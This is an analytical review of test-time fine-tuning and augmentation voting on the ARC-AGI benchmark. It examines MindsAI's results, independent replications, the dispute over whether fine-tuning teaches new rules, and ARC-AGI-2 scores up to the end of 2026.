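
| Model | Direct prediction | AIRV | TTFT and AIRV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base, fully trained | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Small, partly trained | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Large, partly trained | 10 | 18 | 26 |

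The fully trained base model scored 5 with direct prediction, in which it answers without voting or further training. Voting across augmented versions of each task (AIRV) raised the score to 13, and fine-tuning on each task before the vote (TTFT) raised it to 39.

The paper's abstract gives these gains as 260% and 300%, but those figures are ratios, because 13 is 2.6 times 5 and 39 is 3 times 13. The percentage increases are 160% and 200%. Elsewhere in the paper, Cole and Osman correctly call the gains 2.6-fold and 3-fold.

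### Limits of the table

With 100 tasks, a score of 39 has a standard error of √(0.39 × 0.61 / 100), or about 5 points. On another 100 equally hard tasks, the same system could easily score from 29 to 49. Chance still does not plausibly explain the gain from fine-tuning, because after fine-tuning the base model solved at least 26 tasks that it had failed with voting alone. The gain from voting is less certain for any one model, but it was 8, 5 and 8 points across the three models, so it is probably real.

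Cole and Osman did not test fine-tuning without voting, so the 26 points are what fine-tuning adds to a system that already votes. Its effect alone could be larger or smaller. The two techniques might overlap, if both correct stray errors in single cells. Fine-tuning might also make voting more effective, since a vote works better when more predictions are right. The AIRV runs also used beam search, which Cole and Osman do not mention using for direct prediction, so beam search may account for some of the 8 points.

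Comparisons between the models are weaker still. The team lacked the computing power to pretrain the small and large models fully, so it used only about 10% of the data for them. The large model beat the base model before fine-tuning and lost to it afterwards. Cole and Osman conclude that size matters more for a model with frozen weights, while pretraining on ARC-like tasks matters more for one that trains during the test. This may be right, but the large and base models differ in both size and pretraining, and a five-point lead is within the noise. The large model may also have done worse because it was slower to fine-tune. Cole and Osman doubt that this fully explains the result, because the small model also gained less from fine-tuning than the base model did. A base model pretrained on 10% of the data would have helped settle the question.

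### Independent tests

Guillermo Barbadillo, a 2024 contestant, tried the technique after hearing the MindsAI team describe it in an interview. The team had said that a model trained on RE-ARC, the generator for the public training tasks, would score about 1% on the test set, and 23% with their test-time techniques. Barbadillo's work log, *Iteration 4. Test time fine-tuning* (2024), starts with a language model that scored 6.5% on the public evaluation tasks. Fine-tuning it on their demonstration pairs, with one pair held out as the practice question, raised the score only to 7.2%. Adding rotations, flips and colour swaps raised it to 16.8%. Most of the gain came from practising on these altered versions, which surprised Barbadillo, who had expected the unaltered pairs to work better.

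Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, ran the most detailed published tests. They first trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic ARC-like tasks. They then chose 80 public evaluation tasks, 20 at each of four levels of difficulty, and trained a separate set of LoRA weights for each task on up to 250 examples. To see which parts mattered, they removed them one at a time:

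| Version | Tasks solved out of 80 |
|---|---:|
| No test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| No augmentations in the training examples | 13 |
| Each pair trained on alone, with no other pairs shown | 18 |
| One set of LoRA weights for all tasks | 22 |
| Training only on the held-out output | 26 |

Akyürek and colleagues sometimes label these totals as percentages, but they also describe a loss of 16 tasks as a 55% drop, which is correct only if 29 is a number of tasks. The full method therefore solved 29 tasks, or about 36% of the sample.

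Augmentation again made the largest difference. The results support MindsAI's practice of showing the remaining pairs alongside the held-out one. The last row is closest to MindsAI's training objective. The full version also trains the model to predict the demonstration outputs, much as the ARChitects did, but its lead of three tasks is too small to show that the extra training helps. Akyürek and colleagues chose their training settings using these same 80 tasks, which may have inflated the full method's score.

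They then applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 400 public evaluation tasks. Test-time training and voting together raised its score from 18.3% to 47.1%. The same procedure raised the score of Li and colleagues' grid-predicting model to 53.0%. That model then solved 73.5% of the tasks that Li and colleagues' program-writing model could solve, up from 42.2%. Test-time training thus removed much of the apparent difference between the tasks suited to direct prediction and those suited to program writing.

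Results on public tasks can overstate performance. Akyürek and colleagues' system, combined with Li and colleagues' program writer, scored about 62% on the public tasks but 47.5% on the semi-private ones. Cole and Osman's table has the advantage of using only private tasks.

The benefit was also smaller outside ARC. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly language-based reasoning tasks, test-time training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. It helped most with tasks that follow a regular pattern, such as matching brackets. Accuracy fell on the task of evaluating logical expressions, which requires several steps.

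### Why the method suited a small budget

The contest limits applied only to the submitted run. MindsAI did the pretraining, which took the most compute, beforehand on Google's chips. The submitted run had about one minute or seven minutes per task, depending on the limit, which was enough to train a small model briefly.

Memory was another constraint. AdamW, a common training algorithm, stores four numbers for each weight: the weight, its latest gradient (the direction in which to change it) and two running averages. At four bytes per number, full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes per weight, plus space for intermediate results. The 660-million-parameter model that MindsAI used in 2025 would need about 10.6 gigabytes, which fits on the 16-gigabyte P100 from the 2024 contest. An 8-billion-parameter model would need 128 gigabytes.

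Barbadillo ran into both limits with Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. It could handle long enough texts only with its weights compressed to four bits each, and 1,000 training steps would then have taken about 56 hours on the contest machine. Barbadillo decided to look for a smaller model. The final entry used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, alongside program synthesis, and scored 40% on the private set, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) in *ARC Prize 2024*.

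The ARChitects fitted a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, within the compute limits by training only LoRA weights, and came within two points of MindsAI. Larger models still left little time to spare. Akyürek and colleagues needed about 12 hours on an A100, a much faster chip than the P100, to train on and answer 100 tasks.

Chollet and colleagues estimate that a contest entry could use about $10 of computing, or 10 cents per task. Entries to the public leaderboard for commercial models could use up to $10,000, yet their top score was similar. The organisers took this as a sign that better algorithms could matter more than massive computing power. The $10 does not include pretraining, so it is evidence only that the method was cheap to run.

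Pretraining is done once, whereas a program search starts again with every task. Ryan Greenblatt's public entry had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per task and scored 43%. Chollet and colleagues estimate that this approach would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks. Brute-force search with hand-written operations cost much less, but its best single entry under the contest limits scored 40%, 15 points below MindsAI.

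### Learning a rule or bringing out old knowledge

Fine-tuning clearly raises scores, but researchers disagree about why. Cole and Osman think it lets the model form new abstractions. A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, and earlier research suggests that with longer training, useful but complex features move into the earlier layers. Cole and Osman propose that long pretraining on ARC-like tasks establishes the model's basic expectations about the puzzles in these earlier layers, which would leave more room in the later layers for features specific to the new task. They point out that the fully trained base model gained the most from fine-tuning, but they did not examine the layers.

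Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, argues that fine-tuning mainly brings out knowledge that the model already has but fails to use. Ouellette objects that earlier tests could not rule this out, because models may have seen the public tasks, or similar synthetic ones, in training. In Ouellette's own experiment, a model trained on 14 simple rules, such as flipping a grid or moving its contents one cell to the right. The test used seven other rules, most of them new combinations of the same operations, with ten examples of each. The system was a version of Barbadillo's, with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model and LoRA:

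| Version | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Language pretraining, augmentations and TTFT | 90% |
| Language pretraining and augmentations, no TTFT | 50% |
| Augmentations and TTFT, no language pretraining | 36% |
| TTFT only, with no language pretraining and fewer augmentations | 10% |

Some of the augmentations revealed test rules. For example, mirroring a task in which everything moves right produces one in which everything moves left, which was one of the seven test rules. Without language pretraining, the model solved 90% of the examples of that rule when it trained with all the augmentations, and none when Ouellette removed those that revealed test rules. Ouellette concludes that most of the performance came from pretraining, and found no substantial evidence that TTFT can teach a model a new kind of task. Ouellette's own program-search system, GridCoder 2, solved 80% of the examples without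 language pretraining.

The experiment shows how much fine-tuning depends on the training before it, but its case against learning is weaker. Ouellette did not test a model with neither language pretraining nor TTFT, so the table does not show how much TTFT added to the models that started from scratch. Those models also saw only 14 rules. In Kirsch and colleagues' image experiments, a network needed thousands of different tasks to become a general learner, and MindsAI's pretraining aimed for similar variety. A model that has only memorised 14 rules is a poor test of what TTFT can do after such pretraining.

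Even the pretrained model's results are open to both readings. It solved none of the examples that combined a colour change with a diagonal move before fine-tuning, and 90% afterwards. It had probably already learned both operations, so Ouellette can call this bringing out old knowledge, but it had not previously managed to combine them in this way. Chollet and colleagues take a position in between, describing test-time training as a shallow recombination of the many specialised functions already stored in a model's weights.

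MindsAI's scores don't show whether fine-tuning teaches the model something new or makes it more likely to give answers it could already produce. A fully trained model might gain more from fine-tuning because it has more room for new features, or because it has more existing knowledge to draw on. Sampling many answers from the frozen model on tasks it solves only after fine-tuning would be more informative. The case for new learning would be stronger if the correct grid almost never appeared in those samples. If it appeared fairly often, fine-tuning would mostly be making an available answer more likely.

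### Systems without language pretraining

CompressARC, a small network by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, does not use a pretrained language model. It has 76,000 parameters, starts with random weights and trains only on the task it has to solve. The training favours the shortest description that reproduces the task's known grids, on the principle that a simple rule is more likely to work on the test input. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2, taking about 20 minutes per task on a consumer graphics card.

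The network started from random weights, which store no knowledge, so its results are the clearest evidence that test-time training can do more than bring out stored knowledge. However, its designers built some symmetries into it, and it failed to solve most tasks.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its own answer. It scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. TRM uses no language data, but it trains on many ARC tasks, including the demonstration pairs of the test tasks, with 1,000 augmented versions of each pair. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a public version of the model in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*. It solved 29.25% of the tasks with a single prediction and 40% with a vote over 1,000 augmented versions, which is further evidence for the kind of voting that MindsAI uses. The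 model also receives a label identifying each task, and its score fell to zero when they replaced the labels with wrong ones. This version therefore has to train on a new task under that task's own label before it can solve it.

Training on many tasks together seems to matter a lot. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that also starts from random weights and trains on all the tasks at once. It scored 44% on the public evaluation tasks, at a total cost of 67 cents for training and prediction. When Vakde trained it on each task separately, as CompressARC does, the score fell to 20%. A model can evidently learn much of what ARC-AGI-1 requires from other ARC tasks, without general knowledge of language. MindsAI's pretraining included this kind of training on a much larger scale, in addition to language and code.

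### ARC-AGI scores at the end of 2026

Newer systems have far surpassed MindsAI's published results. On ARC-AGI-1, Akyürek and colleagues list OpenAI's o3 at 82.8%, compared with 55.5% for MindsAI's 2024 entry. The change on ARC-AGI-2 has been even larger:

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MindsAI's contest entry | 2025 | 12.64% | Under $0.50 |
| NVARC's contest entry | 2025 | 24.03% | $0.20 |
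| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | December 2025 | 54% | About $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 85.0% | – |
| Frieder's contest system | December 2026 | 87.22% | Under $0.50 |
| Yi-Chia Chen's contest entry | December 2026 | 91.25% | Under $0.50 |

The scores come from different sets of tasks, so small differences mean little. ARC Prize published the costs for NVARC and the two commercial systems of 2025. Poetiq's software has Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers, which raised the score from 31% and the cost from $0.81 per task. The GPT-5.5 score comes from There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2* page. The limit for contest entries, about 42 cents per task, is based on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which gives a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks. These costs exclude training before the test.

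For about a year, the best scores required expensive commercial models. That was no longer true in the 2026 contest. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks, with Chen's entry ahead of Tufa Labs's.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed a 176-billion-parameter language model to run on four L4 GPUs for 12 hours, the same allowance that MindsAI had in 2025. Several copies of the model write and test programs for each task, and another step inspects and revises their answers. In 2024, direct prediction with a small model worked better on the contest machine because writing enough programs took too much computing. With a much stronger model, program writing now fits within the limits and scores far higher than MindsAI's 2025 entry did on the same hardware.
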